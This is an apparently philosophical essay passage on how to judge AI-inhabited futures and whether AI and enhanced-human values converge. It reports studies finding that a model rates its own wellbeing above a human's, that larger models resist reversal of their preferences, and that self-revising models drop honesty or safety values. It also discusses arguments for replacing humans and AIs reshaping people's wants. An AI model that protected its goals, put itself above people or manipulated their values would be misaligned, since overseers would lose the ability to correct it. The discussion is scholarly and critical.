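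The theories agree in practice because of how human minds work. Few people can stay happy for long without company or anything to do. Someone designing a mind from scratch could remove that limit, and the theories would then recommend very different designs. AI researchers call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, in which two measures that agree in ordinary cases diverge when someone maximizes one of them.

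Two imagined worlds use the same resources. In the world of bliss, every mind feels the most intense pleasure that matter can produce, and does nothing else. It has no friends, memories or projects, and it wants only for the feeling to continue, which it does. Matter arranged in this way is usually called "hedonium", and *Morally valuable post-human futures?* reports that some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, view such scenarios as highly positive. In the world of striving, people live for centuries, prove theorems, explore planets and form deep friendships. They also often fail and are sometimes miserable.

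For a hedonist, the world of bliss is far better. An objective-list theorist who values knowledge, friendship and achievement will usually prefer the world of striving. But most lists also include pleasure, so she has to say how much of it would make up for the absence of everything else. If any amount of knowledge is worth some fixed amount of pleasure, a designer can always add enough bliss to outweigh the missing knowledge.

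A preference theorist's answer depends on how she counts desires. Suppose that a mind in the world of bliss has one desire, which is satisfied, while a person in the world of striving has 100 equally strong desires, of which 70 are satisfied and 30 frustrated. The world of bliss scores higher on the proportion of desires satisfied (100% to 70%), but the world of striving scores higher on the number satisfied minus the number frustrated (40 to 1). A designer could exceed both scores on the second measure by building a mind with 1,000 strong desires that seven be a prime number. As in Parfit's drug example, adding easily satisfied desires raises the score, though these desires need no daily dose to satisfy them.

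Shiller's proposal to create the beings with the best lives therefore lacks its most important part, a theory of what makes a life good. Depending on the theory, the result could be a galaxy of philosophers or a galaxy of hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), and whoever chose the wrong theory might create something with almost no value by the right one.

### How many minds

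A judge who has settled what makes a life good must still decide how to add lives together. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life with wellbeing *w* contributes *w* − *c*, so it adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds the level *c*.

Suppose a small colony has 100 units of energy. An enhanced human uses ten units and has a wellbeing of 8. A simple artificial mind uses one unit and has a wellbeing of 2, which makes its life mildly pleasant. The colony can support ten enhanced humans or 100 simple minds.

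| View | Ten enhanced humans at 8 | 100 simple minds at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 80 | 200 |
| Critical level of 1 | 70 | 100 |
| Critical level of 3 | 50 | −100 |

The simple minds do better if *c* is below 4/3, and the enhanced humans do better if it is above. Who should live in the colony could therefore depend on a small difference in *c*, which nobody knows how to measure.

Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. On the total view, for any population of wonderful lives there is a better one made up of a vast number of lives barely worth living, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Among biological humans this is mostly a thought experiment, but a civilisation that could copy minds easily might face the choice. A critical level of 3 avoids this conclusion, but it implies that creating one tormented mind can be less bad than creating 20 contented ones. Adding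 20 minds with a wellbeing of 2 would change the total by −20, while adding one tormented mind at −10 would change it by only −13.

Counting AI minds is also difficult because millions of instances of the same model can run at once. If every instance counts separately, the easiest way to improve the world might be to copy the happiest program over and over. But if exact copies count only once, switching off all but one would not make the world worse, which seems wrong if each is enjoying itself. Shiller agrees that a world of identical beings would lack something, however good their lives were, but does not say how much.

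### If the moral truth is alien

A moral realist can say that these questions have correct answers, but those answers might appal most people. If hedonism and the total view are both true, the best use of a galaxy may be to convert as much of it as possible into hedonium, including people and everything they have built. The research organisation Forethought has published an essay on whether AIs should make most high-stakes decisions instead of humans. It discusses the worry that AIs pursuing what is good might create something alien to human values.

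Realists hold that "good" has only ever meant good by an impartial measure, so such a future could be good "in a human sense", odd as that may seem. When people ask whether something is good, they want to know more than whether it suits their tastes, and they accept that they could be mistaken. An ancient slaveholder would also have found equality between the sexes alien, but that did not make it bad. The impartial measure also includes humans, whose joys and pains count as much as anyone else's.

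An impartial measure of value is a fair account of what people mean by "good", but it gives them little protection. An impartial judge can give a family's interests their full weight and still conclude that the atoms in their house would do more good if used for something else.

Alienness is also some evidence that a moral theory is false. Philosophers test theories largely by comparing them with considered judgements about cases, and a theory that recommends dissolving everybody into bliss conflicts sharply with those judgements. The realist may answer that our judgements developed among ordinary humans and are unreliable about designed minds, just as common sense is unreliable about quantum physics. But physicists accepted quantum mechanics because the experimental evidence was so strong, and ethics has no obvious equivalent. An argument for a repellent moral conclusion therefore needs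 premises that people would find even harder to give up than their objection to the conclusion. Shiller tries to provide this by starting from our duty not to ruin the climate, but his argument also needs the much less secure claim that the end of humanity would be only a small loss for us.

If people would come to accept the alien view after good reflection, it would also pass the second standard, and their initial shock would be like a child's on hearing what adults enjoy. If no amount of reflection could bring any human to care about it, the realist can still call the future good, but she can't give humans a reason to want it that they would ever recognise. Realism alone does not settle whether AIs and enhanced humans would be more likely to discover and accept such a truth, because that depends on how their values develop.

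### Uncertainty about consciousness

A hedonist would see no value in a galaxy of unconscious machines, because nobody in it would feel anything, and nothing else about the machines could make up for that. A preference theorist might say that an unconscious system can have goals and achieve them, and an objective-list theorist might count its discoveries as knowledge. But many people would doubt that achieving goals or gaining knowledge was good *for* such a system.

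Shiller suggests that if artificial neurons can do everything natural ones do, builders could make creatures that act just like us, and there would be considerable pressure to think that they have experiences too. The neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees with the usual assumption behind such arguments, that computation is enough for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, so even a perfect imitation of human conversation would be little evidence of consciousness. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely along current trajectories but would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing.

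Someone who is unsure whether AIs would be conscious can compare the expected value of each future. Suppose that a human future is worth 100, and an AI future is worth 300 if the AIs are conscious and nothing if they are not. The AI future then has the higher expected value if the probability that they are conscious is greater than one third. Some defenders of unaligned AI add that AIs might be more conscious than humans. If that made their future worth 3,000, replacing humans would have the higher expected value even at a probability of 4%. Few people would want to bet humanity on a 4% chance, which is a reason to be wary of the method when one of the guessed values can be so large.

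Conscious AIs might also suffer. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they are conscious and happy (a value of 300), a 20% chance that they are conscious and miserable (−200), and a 40% chance that they feel nothing (0). The expected value of the AI future is then 120 − 40 = 80, so the human future is better after all, even though there is a 60% chance that the AIs are conscious.

People could also do wrong before any handover. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from threatening humanity without mistreating them. In Christiano's simulated civilisation, for example, the programmers would have to deceive the members about the world they lived in to find out whether they were fit to inherit our world, and perhaps leave them in the simulation if they failed.

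Waiting often has more expected value than deciding now. In the simplest version of the example, with *p* at one half, immediate replacement has an expected value of 150. If people instead wait until they know whether AIs are conscious, they can choose the better option, which is worth 300 if the AIs are conscious and 100 if they are not. That averages 200, or 196 if the delay reduces the future's value by 2%. This assumes that researchers will eventually find a reliable test. If they never do, keeping a large human population alongside the AIs would at least ensure that the future contains someone who can enjoy it.

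## Whether the values of AIs and enhanced humans would converge

The AIs and enhanced humans of the imagined society share nearly all their values, but real ones might not. Enhanced humans might disagree among themselves, AIs might disagree among themselves, and the two groups might disagree with each other. Agreement within each group wouldn't guarantee agreement between them, since all the humans could care most about friendship and all the AIs about mathematical proofs. Agreement between the groups is the most demanding outcome, because if every AI shared the values of every enhanced human, the humans would also have to share each other's values.

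Values can converge because competition spreads some at the expense of others, or because people conform to their neighbours. Philosophers have mostly asked whether minds would come to agree by learning more and thinking better.

### One end point or many

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, represents an AI's goal as a point in a space of possible goals. The point moves whenever the AI revises its goal, and its path is the AI's value trajectory. An end point is where a trajectory stops. There might be one end point, several or very many, or trajectories might never stop.

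The same picture applies to people. If there is only one end point, everyone who reflects for long enough will arrive at the same values. If almost every point is an end point, people and AIs will mostly keep the values they began with. If there are several end points, the outcome depends on the starting position, much as rain flows to different seas depending on which side of a ridge it falls. Whether two minds come to agree then depends on whether they start on the same side of the ridge, rather than on how similar their values are at first.

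The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formalised in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It therefore implies that intelligent agents could end up with very many different values. Häggström explains why a highly intelligent AI might keep even a silly goal. Suppose an AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the only measure it has, the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would usually keep its goal. One exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first AI took up ecosystem protection.

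Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a superintelligent AI would, by definition, be better than humans at nearly everything, including ethics, and would therefore realise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that understanding an ethical claim is different from caring about it. An AI that cares only about winning at Go could work out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, and still kill them if that improved its chances. He concedes that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what his opponents deny.

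The argument also fits a machine with one explicit goal much better than it fits people. Häggström thinks that people lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any, so they try out various aims and are easily influenced. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, expects the first human-level AIs to be equally untidy. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*, Soares predicts that their behaviour will depend on the details of how they resolve their inner tensions. The values of such minds, human or artificial, could change a great deal. We can't predict how from the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely.

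### Whether reason leads everyone to the same place

Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* traces the dispute to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Followers of Hume think learning about the world can show you how to get what you want, but gives you no reason to want something else. Kantians, as the post describes them, think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge.

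The post suggests that superintelligent AIs might converge on the same values by discovering a God or a cosmic purpose. Knowledge is useful for almost any goal, so they would try to understand the universe as fully as they could, and such a discovery might change what all of them want. Enhanced humans could presumably make the same discovery. There is little evidence that this would happen, though nobody can rule it out.

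A reader of the post objects that it misrepresents Kant, because his basic moral principle is purely formal and does not prescribe a particular end. If that is right, two enhanced humans could both follow the principle perfectly, by never lying to each other or using each other merely as tools, and still want to fill the galaxy with different things. Kantian convergence also applies only to rational agents with conscious goals and plans, and the post allows that a machine could be extremely effective at getting what it wants without being rational in this sense.

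Moral realists can offer a different argument, that minds converge on moral truths as they converge on truths about physics. Häggström points out that this requires three things: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Someone who gave each part a 60% chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole about 22%. If it held, AIs and enhanced humans would converge with each other as well as among themselves, because it applies to any sufficiently intelligent agent.

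### Agreement among people so far

Human history might offer a more modest reason for optimism. Many moral disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information could settle their disagreement. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the status of women have also improved in much of the world by most modern people's standards, so perhaps everyone's values are slowly converging.

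Survey evidence on whether human values converge is mixed. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports a rise in "emancipative" values, which put personal freedom ahead of obedience to the group. It uses data up to 2008 on between 81 and 93 societies from the World Values Survey, in which people around the world have answered many of the same questions since 1981. Some earlier theorists had expected modern technology and trade to make all countries increasingly like Western democracies.

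Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, measured how far apart countries' values were across seven rounds of a survey. They put answers to 40 questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries on a scale from 0 to 1, then compared the spread of country averages for each question across the rounds. The spread tended to grow for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom, rising 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and 61% on whether euthanasia is.

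The two findings are compatible, because countries can move in the same direction at different speeds. Between about 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Income per person had roughly doubled in both places from a similar starting point, so reaching similar incomes did not bring their attitudes closer together.

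Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries had become more alike, and that the worldwide divergence had slowed. In 33 countries with data from each of the last three decades, values were no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. This pattern is consistent with Häggström's several end points, but also with a single end point that some countries are approaching faster than others. The study is strong evidence against the idea that wealth and contact reliably bring values together. It is much weaker evidence about enhanced humans, since none of its participants had enhanced minds and survey answers can change without careful reflection.

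In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give further reasons not to rely on past moral progress. Modern people judge history by modern values, so they tend to think it has moved in the right direction. The trend may also have been accidental, and would have gone differently if, say, the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Or liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they might not suit an economy where human labour is worthless.

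Some past agreement also came from pressure. After years of pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Other progress came because mistreated people organised and protested. This can't help the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day, and it may not help digital minds if their designers build them never to complain.

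### How reflection could drive people apart

People today have done very little moral reflection, which may be why their views are still fairly close. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers will still be near each other, whatever direction each takes, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart, even if their directions differed only slightly at first.

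They describe reflection as at least partly a random walk, which has a simple mathematical form. If two people start together and each takes *n* steps of length 1 in random directions, the typical distance between them (the root mean square) is

√(2*n*),

which is about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. But this assumes that nothing pulls them back. Suppose that before each step, both walkers also drift a tenth of the way towards some shared point. The typical distance then never rises above about 3.2, however long they walk. The picture therefore shows how disagreement could grow, but it can't show that it will, because that depends on whether anything draws reflective people towards the same values.

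MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that anything would push values strongly enough toward the convergence they have in mind. It is demanding, because most people with power would have to form an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring such a future about. They argue that this is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true.

If moral realism is true, reflective people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, but most of them will probably find the truth strange or even alien. On one view, a person who sincerely judges an act wrong is always somewhat motivated to avoid it. People might then prefer not to find out what they morally ought to do, just as many avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. On the rival view, people can believe they should give more without wanting to, so everyone might accept the truth but few might act on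 it.

This part of the argument depends on the moral truth being unwelcome. If that truth were close to ordinary kindness, people would have little reason to avoid it. The argument may also apply less to AIs, which might not have comforts or family loyalties to protect. So under moral realism, AIs could come to agree with one another on the correct values while humans avoided them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if realism is false, convergence is difficult because reflection leaves too many questions open, which they call "free parameters". Even two committed hedonists would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of the vast range of possible experiences are best. People with other theories would also need to agree on how to trade different goods against each other and how quickly extra amounts of a good lose value. The method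 of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give intuition compared with simplicity, or how far to follow an argument away from one's original views.

Small chances of disagreement add up quickly. Suppose there are ten such questions, and two people have an 80% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. Their chance of agreeing on all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even with a 95% chance on each question, it is only about 60%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because people who agree on one question often agree on related ones. But convergence would still require shared human nature to determine many details that it has never had to determine before.

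Powerful AI advisers could help people correct factual errors and find flaws in their reasoning. Each person might be able to simulate billions of reflections, some lasting millions of years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many people to ignore the results. You may suspect that endless reflection would convince you that your partner's interests deserve no special weight, but you would probably still buy them a birthday present. Others would ask for advice only within limits, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook.

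Enhancement could widen these differences. Some people might remain basically human, others might turn themselves into biological posthumans, and others might upload their minds and modify them in many ways. Two sisters who agreed about nearly everything at 30 might have little in common at 300, especially if they also chose different AI advisers.

None of this shows that people would disagree about murder or torture. MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking for agreement on the best use of the galaxies. People who don't reach that agreement could still share enough values to live together peacefully, or could trade with one another.

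### Small differences under extreme optimisation

The remaining disagreement matters more the worse one person's ideal future would be by another's values. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, meaning a future can lose nearly all its worth by lacking just one thing. For example, if people lost the capacity for boredom, they might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience. If the future had no consciousness, nobody would be there to enjoy it.

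Whether value is fragile depends on how its parts combine. A future that scores 10 out of 10 for pleasure, 0 for variety and 10 for contact with reality is worth nothing if we multiply the scores, but two thirds of the maximum if we add them. Yudkowsky's examples are most worrying if the parts multiply. The researcher Katja Grace has also pointed out that his examples are quite specific ways of getting values slightly wrong. Each removes something important altogether, whereas somebody who cared a little less than we do about variety might still create a future we would enjoy.

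Extremal Goodhart gives a more general reason to worry about small differences. Among ordinary people, those who laugh a lot are usually happier, so someone choosing between their lives could pick out the happier ones fairly well by counting laughs. But a designer who could build any mind would get the highest count from a machine that did nothing but laugh, and that machine might not be happy.

Scott Alexander applies the same idea to human moral systems, which he compares to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the same track through the city, so it doesn't matter which train you take there. Further on they separate, and passengers who boarded the wrong train end up in Richmond instead of Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers both approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But if each group could remake the universe, utilitarians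 might fill it with drugged rats, and believers might fill it with people singing hymns inside enormous jewelled cubes.

Carlsmith challenges people who fear AI because they think slightly different values would ruin an optimised future. If they are right, humans should fear each other too. By Yudkowsky's standard, Carlsmith's friends who would happily live without contact with reality seem as dangerous as a paperclip maximiser. Even people who all want to maximise pleasure might each favour a slightly different kind, and see galaxies devoted to the others' kinds as largely wasted. The problem is worse among selfish people, since each wants what is best for themselves.

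One reply is that humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, so their values would become similar enough on reflection. Carlsmith accepts that this could be true but calls it a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Extremal Goodhart, as people usually state it, applies to any difference in values, however small, so its defenders need to explain why the differences between humans are small enough to be harmless and those between humans and AIs are not.

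Another reply is that selfish desires are limited, so once people have everything they want for themselves, they may spend the rest of their wealth on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this has some force, but note that billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6% of the $800 billion they could earn from their fortunes at a 5% return. Some selfish desires may also have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival does. Carlsmith points out that if limited desires make humans safer, developers could try to give AIs limited desires too.

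Carlsmith doubts the test itself. It asks how much you would like the universe if some other agent became all-powerful, turned its values into a consistent formula and rearranged everything to score as highly as possible by that formula. Almost nobody would pass, but societies have never depended on anyone passing. People with different values live together partly because laws, rivals and other checks prevent any of them from taking over. He also thinks that even if they did take over, a great many humans would create a far better universe than one full of paperclips.

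This reply is persuasive about humans, who have roughly equal powers, but less reassuring about AIs that could become much stronger than everyone else. Having many competing AIs would not solve the problem if they wanted only staples and thumbtacks and gained nothing from keeping humans alive. Still, the reply lowers the standard an AI has to meet, because if nobody can take over the world, enhanced humans and AIs can differ in many values without ruining the future for each other.

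### What language models have in common

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models' starting values are not random and might be close to human values and to one another.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' preferences grow more alike as the models improve. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. From these choices they estimated how highly each model rated each outcome. They assumed that a model's rating of an outcome *x* varies around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), so the probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is

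Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the ratings of different models and found that those of more capable models were much more similar to each other. They suspect overlapping training data is the cause. The similarity might not last if developers began training their models on very different material.

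The models had not come to share humanity's considered values either. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few people would endorse either preference, though the model might deny the first if asked directly.

It is also unclear whether such choices reveal stable values. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models choose consistently. For example, someone who would rather save ten lives than receive a painting should also prefer saving twenty lives to the painting. They took 100 statements from the earlier study, wrote seven versions of each, ranging from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the statement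 as the versions became more desirable.

The smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed the test 25.3% of the time without reasoning before it answered, and 58.2% of the time with reasoning. Reasoning raised the mid-sized version's pass rate from 54.1% to 74.3% and the full-sized version's from 41.3% to 58.6%. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. The mid-sized version, rather than the largest, was the most consistent both with and without reasoning. The results suggest that reasoning makes a model's preferences more coherent, but two models could become coherent in different ways.

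*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested models that appeared far more alike. The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible responses, each reflecting one of ten basic values, such as security, benevolence or power. They then recorded how often each of ten models picked each value. Five models came from American companies and five from Chinese ones, and the ten included the two that had written the responses. The correlation between any two models' results was at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among 47 people living in the United States, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

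Part of that contrast probably comes from the method. Each person answered just over 100 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000, so chance affected the human results much more. The researchers calculated that their estimate of how often a person chose a given value when it was on offer could be off by as much as 15 percentage points. Still, chance alone seems unlikely to have produced such large differences between people.

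The average human result also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average model result. This is encouraging, but an average can hide disagreement among individuals. If half of humanity loved tradition and the other half hated it, an AI that was indifferent to tradition could match the average exactly and share nobody's view. If enhanced humans remain as varied as the people in this study, AIs could agree closely with humanity on average and still disagree with most people.

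Models differ more when a request forces them to choose between two good things. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on over 300,000 such requests. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests. Only one of the 66 possible pairs had to disagree for a request to count, but on more than 70,000 requests the disagreement extended to most of the models.

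The differences were often between models from different companies. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and Grok and OpenAI's models favoured efficiency. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that in three families of models, values became more tightly clustered with each generation, but the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant moved different models' values in different directions. Shared human writing may therefore make models' values more alike, while each developer's later training makes them differ.

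These results look rather like Alexander's train lines, because the models agree on average over everyday problems but disagree when values conflict. Zhang and colleagues looked for hard cases, so their figures do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. But a powerful AI deciding what to do with a galaxy would face more hard cases than familiar ones.

### When models revise themselves

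Comparing models' values at one moment does not show how the models would change those values if they could. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. In each run, a model started with a blank prompt, wrote a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either revised it again or stopped. The models had no assigned goal in a third of the 54 runs, and in the rest Stroganov asked them to become happier or better.

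Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version onwards. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. But there were also signs that different models ended up with different values. Stroganov measured the overlap between two final prompts by dividing the number of kinds of value they shared by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap was 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between different models, a modest difference but larger than chance would explain.

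Values were not entirely stable within a run either. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped the vocabulary of at least one core value (honesty, helpfulness, safety or acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version of its instructions had included. Some of these losses may mean little, since one Claude model cut its instructions to eight words and had no room for most of them. GPT-4o stopped on its own in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let another run continue for 101 rounds and checked 20 of the steps. The model judged its answers blind and could not reliably tell whether they had improved at any of those steps.

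The experiment is very different from an AI reconsidering its deepest goals, because the models changed only their instructions and not what they had learned in training. Stroganov ran each combination of model and task only three times, and measured what the prompts said rather than how the models behaved. Huang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the values models claimed in a questionnaire and those they acted on, about 0.3 compared with about 0.4 for people.

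Mazeika and colleagues found another sign that models' values might not change much. They asked models to rate futures in which some of the models' own preferences had reversed, and larger models were more averse to reversals of strong preferences. This is what we would expect if more capable AIs tend to protect the goals they already have, though it does not show that they would resist retraining. AIs that protect their goals would agree with one another in the long run only if their training had already given them similar values.

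### AIs and enhanced humans together

Present-day models are much closer to ordinary human values than a paperclip maximiser would be. This closeness makes some agreement between AIs and humans more likely than one might expect from the orthogonality thesis alone. It is weaker evidence that AIs would agree with enhanced humans, because enhancement could move people away from the values in the text that models learned from. An AI that still held the values of the early twenty-first century might then have older values than the people around it.

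AIs and enhanced humans would also influence each other. Enhanced humans would ask AIs for advice about what to value, and developers would train new AIs on what enhanced humans wrote and approved of. If most people consulted the same model, they might come to agree with it and with one another, even if they would have reached very different conclusions by reflecting separately. If they consulted models with different values, each model's users might move closer to its values and further from everyone else's.

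## What agreement between AIs and enhanced humans would show

Even if AIs and enhanced humans came to share the same values, which may be unlikely, their agreement would not show that those values were good by human standards. Two groups whose values change separately can arrive at the same bad values as well as the same good ones.

Three of the four standards involve someone who took no part in the agreement. Present values are those of people alive today, and an agreement among their successors doesn't change what they care about. What people alive today would endorse after good reflection depends on where they start, and enhanced humans may have lost the attachments that reflection would start from. An impartial measure counts beings whom both AIs and enhanced humans might overlook. If they all thought the suffering of simple digital minds was unimportant, their agreement would make things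 worse for those minds, because nobody would be left to object.

Agreement between AIs and enhanced humans comes closer to showing that the future's inhabitants would approve of their world, but people can share values and still hate the world they live in. They might all value solitude, for example, but live on a crowded planet. Wanting the same thing might even lead them to fight. In a story that Kant retells, Francis I of France and Charles V both wanted Milan, and Francis declared that he wanted exactly what his "brother" Charles wanted. Some of the future's inhabitants may also have refused enhancement, and their approval counts too.

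AIs and humans who want the same kind of world usually have less reason to go to war over it, and such a war could be a disaster by all four standards. Someone could welcome their agreement for that practical reason without thinking it shows which values are right.

### What made them agree

If AIs and enhanced humans agreed about values, what their agreement showed would depend on its cause. Similarly, matching stories from two witnesses are good evidence of what happened, unless the witnesses talked to each other first.

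Suppose an AI and an enhanced human both answer a yes-or-no moral question that has a correct answer. Yes and no are equally likely to be correct in advance, and each judge is right 70% of the time. If they reason independently, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If the human copies the AI, they always agree, and the chance stays at 70%. If she copies it half the time, the chance is about 75%.

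Agreement between two independent judges makes an answer more likely to be correct only if the judges are right more than half the time. If each were right 40% of the time, an answer they agreed on would have only about a 31% chance of being correct.

The most reassuring cause of agreement would be that AIs and enhanced humans had independently discovered a truth. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, based on phenomena as different as the jiggling of particles in water and the blue of the sky. They gave nearly the same figure, which would have been very unlikely if atoms did not exist. Comparable evidence for a moral truth would be agreement between AIs and humans who began with very different values and had little contact. Even then, they might value the same things only because those things are useful. Energy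 and knowledge help with almost any goal, so agreement that they are worth having would be weak evidence that they are good in themselves.

Agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from a shared origin. AIs that learn from human writing may care about kindness only because the writers did. Treating their agreement as confirmation would then be like Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The agreement would add little to whatever reason we already had for thinking that kindness is worth caring about. By the standard of present values, it would still be good that the AIs had kept something we care about.

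If one side has influenced the other, their agreement may show only which of them was easier to move.

### A worked example of influence

Suppose humans weight relationships, pleasure and knowledge at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while AIs weight them at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. In each round, humans move 30% of the way towards the AIs' current weights, and AIs move 10% of the way towards the humans'. The gap between them therefore shrinks by 40% a round. For relationships, the weights change like this:

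| Round | Humans | AIs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | less than 0.01 |

Because humans move three times as fast as the AIs, each final weight is one quarter of the humans' starting weight plus three quarters of the AIs'. For relationships, that gives 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. Pleasure ends at 0.15 and knowledge at 0.65.

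The AIs and enhanced humans agree completely, but relationships have lost most of the weight that humans gave them. For example, a woman might be choosing between a family holiday, worth 8 units of relationships, and a course, worth 5 units of knowledge. By her original weights, the holiday scores 4 and the course 1. By her final weights, the holiday scores 1.6 and the course 3.25, so she takes the course.

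If the speeds were swapped, the gap would close just as quickly, but both sides would end with relationships at 0.4. Someone who measured only the gap could not tell the two histories apart. To test whether both sides are converging on a truth, one could check whether they would still end up in the same place if they had started elsewhere or moved at different speeds. In this example, the end point depends entirely on where they start and how fast they move.

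The model leaves out a great deal. It goes back to a 1974 model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people reach a consensus by repeatedly averaging their opinions. As Tomašev and colleagues explain, Friedkin and Johnsen extended DeGroot's model in 1990 by letting people stay partly attached to their original views, which usually leads to lasting disagreement. If both sides also move a tenth of the way back towards their own starting weights in every round, humans settle at 0.26 for relationships and AIs at 0.18. A small attachment to old values can even reverse the outcome. If only the humans feel this pull, they drift towards the AIs' values at first, but both sides eventually settle at the humans' original 0.5, because nothing pulls the AIs back to their own starting weights.

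People also learn from experience. A woman who neglected her friends for ten years might find herself lonely and change her mind. Tomašev and colleagues include this kind of learning in their model, along with friends' influence, random exploration and a changing environment. Their simulated assistants learn from their users, and people rely more on an assistant that agrees with them. This can create "trust traps", in which a person and an assistant continue to agree with each other while both become poorly matched to the world around them.

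Simple averaging also ignores reasons, so a person who has heard an excellent argument counts the same as one who is tired of arguing.

Mutual influence can also make people overconfident. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who gather noisy evidence about some quantity and consult a single AI. The AI pools everyone's opinions and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

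With *N* − 1 people, let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group is certain to miss the truth if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

For 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough. Fact-checking and outside evidence could break the loop, and people may trust an AI less when its answers reflect the views of more people. In real conversations with GPT models, Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of users' ideas after new versions came out, though in some cases diversity rose over time.

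### When an AI can satisfy people by changing them

Nobody knows how to write out everything that humans value, so developers might tell a powerful AI to find out what people want and provide it. This plan assumes that people's wants stay fairly steady while the AI studies them. Schools, religions and advertisers have always shifted those wants to some extent, but genetic engineering, brain implants and new drugs might shift them almost anywhere. The AI could then succeed either by providing what people already want or by changing what they want. This is known as the mutable values problem.

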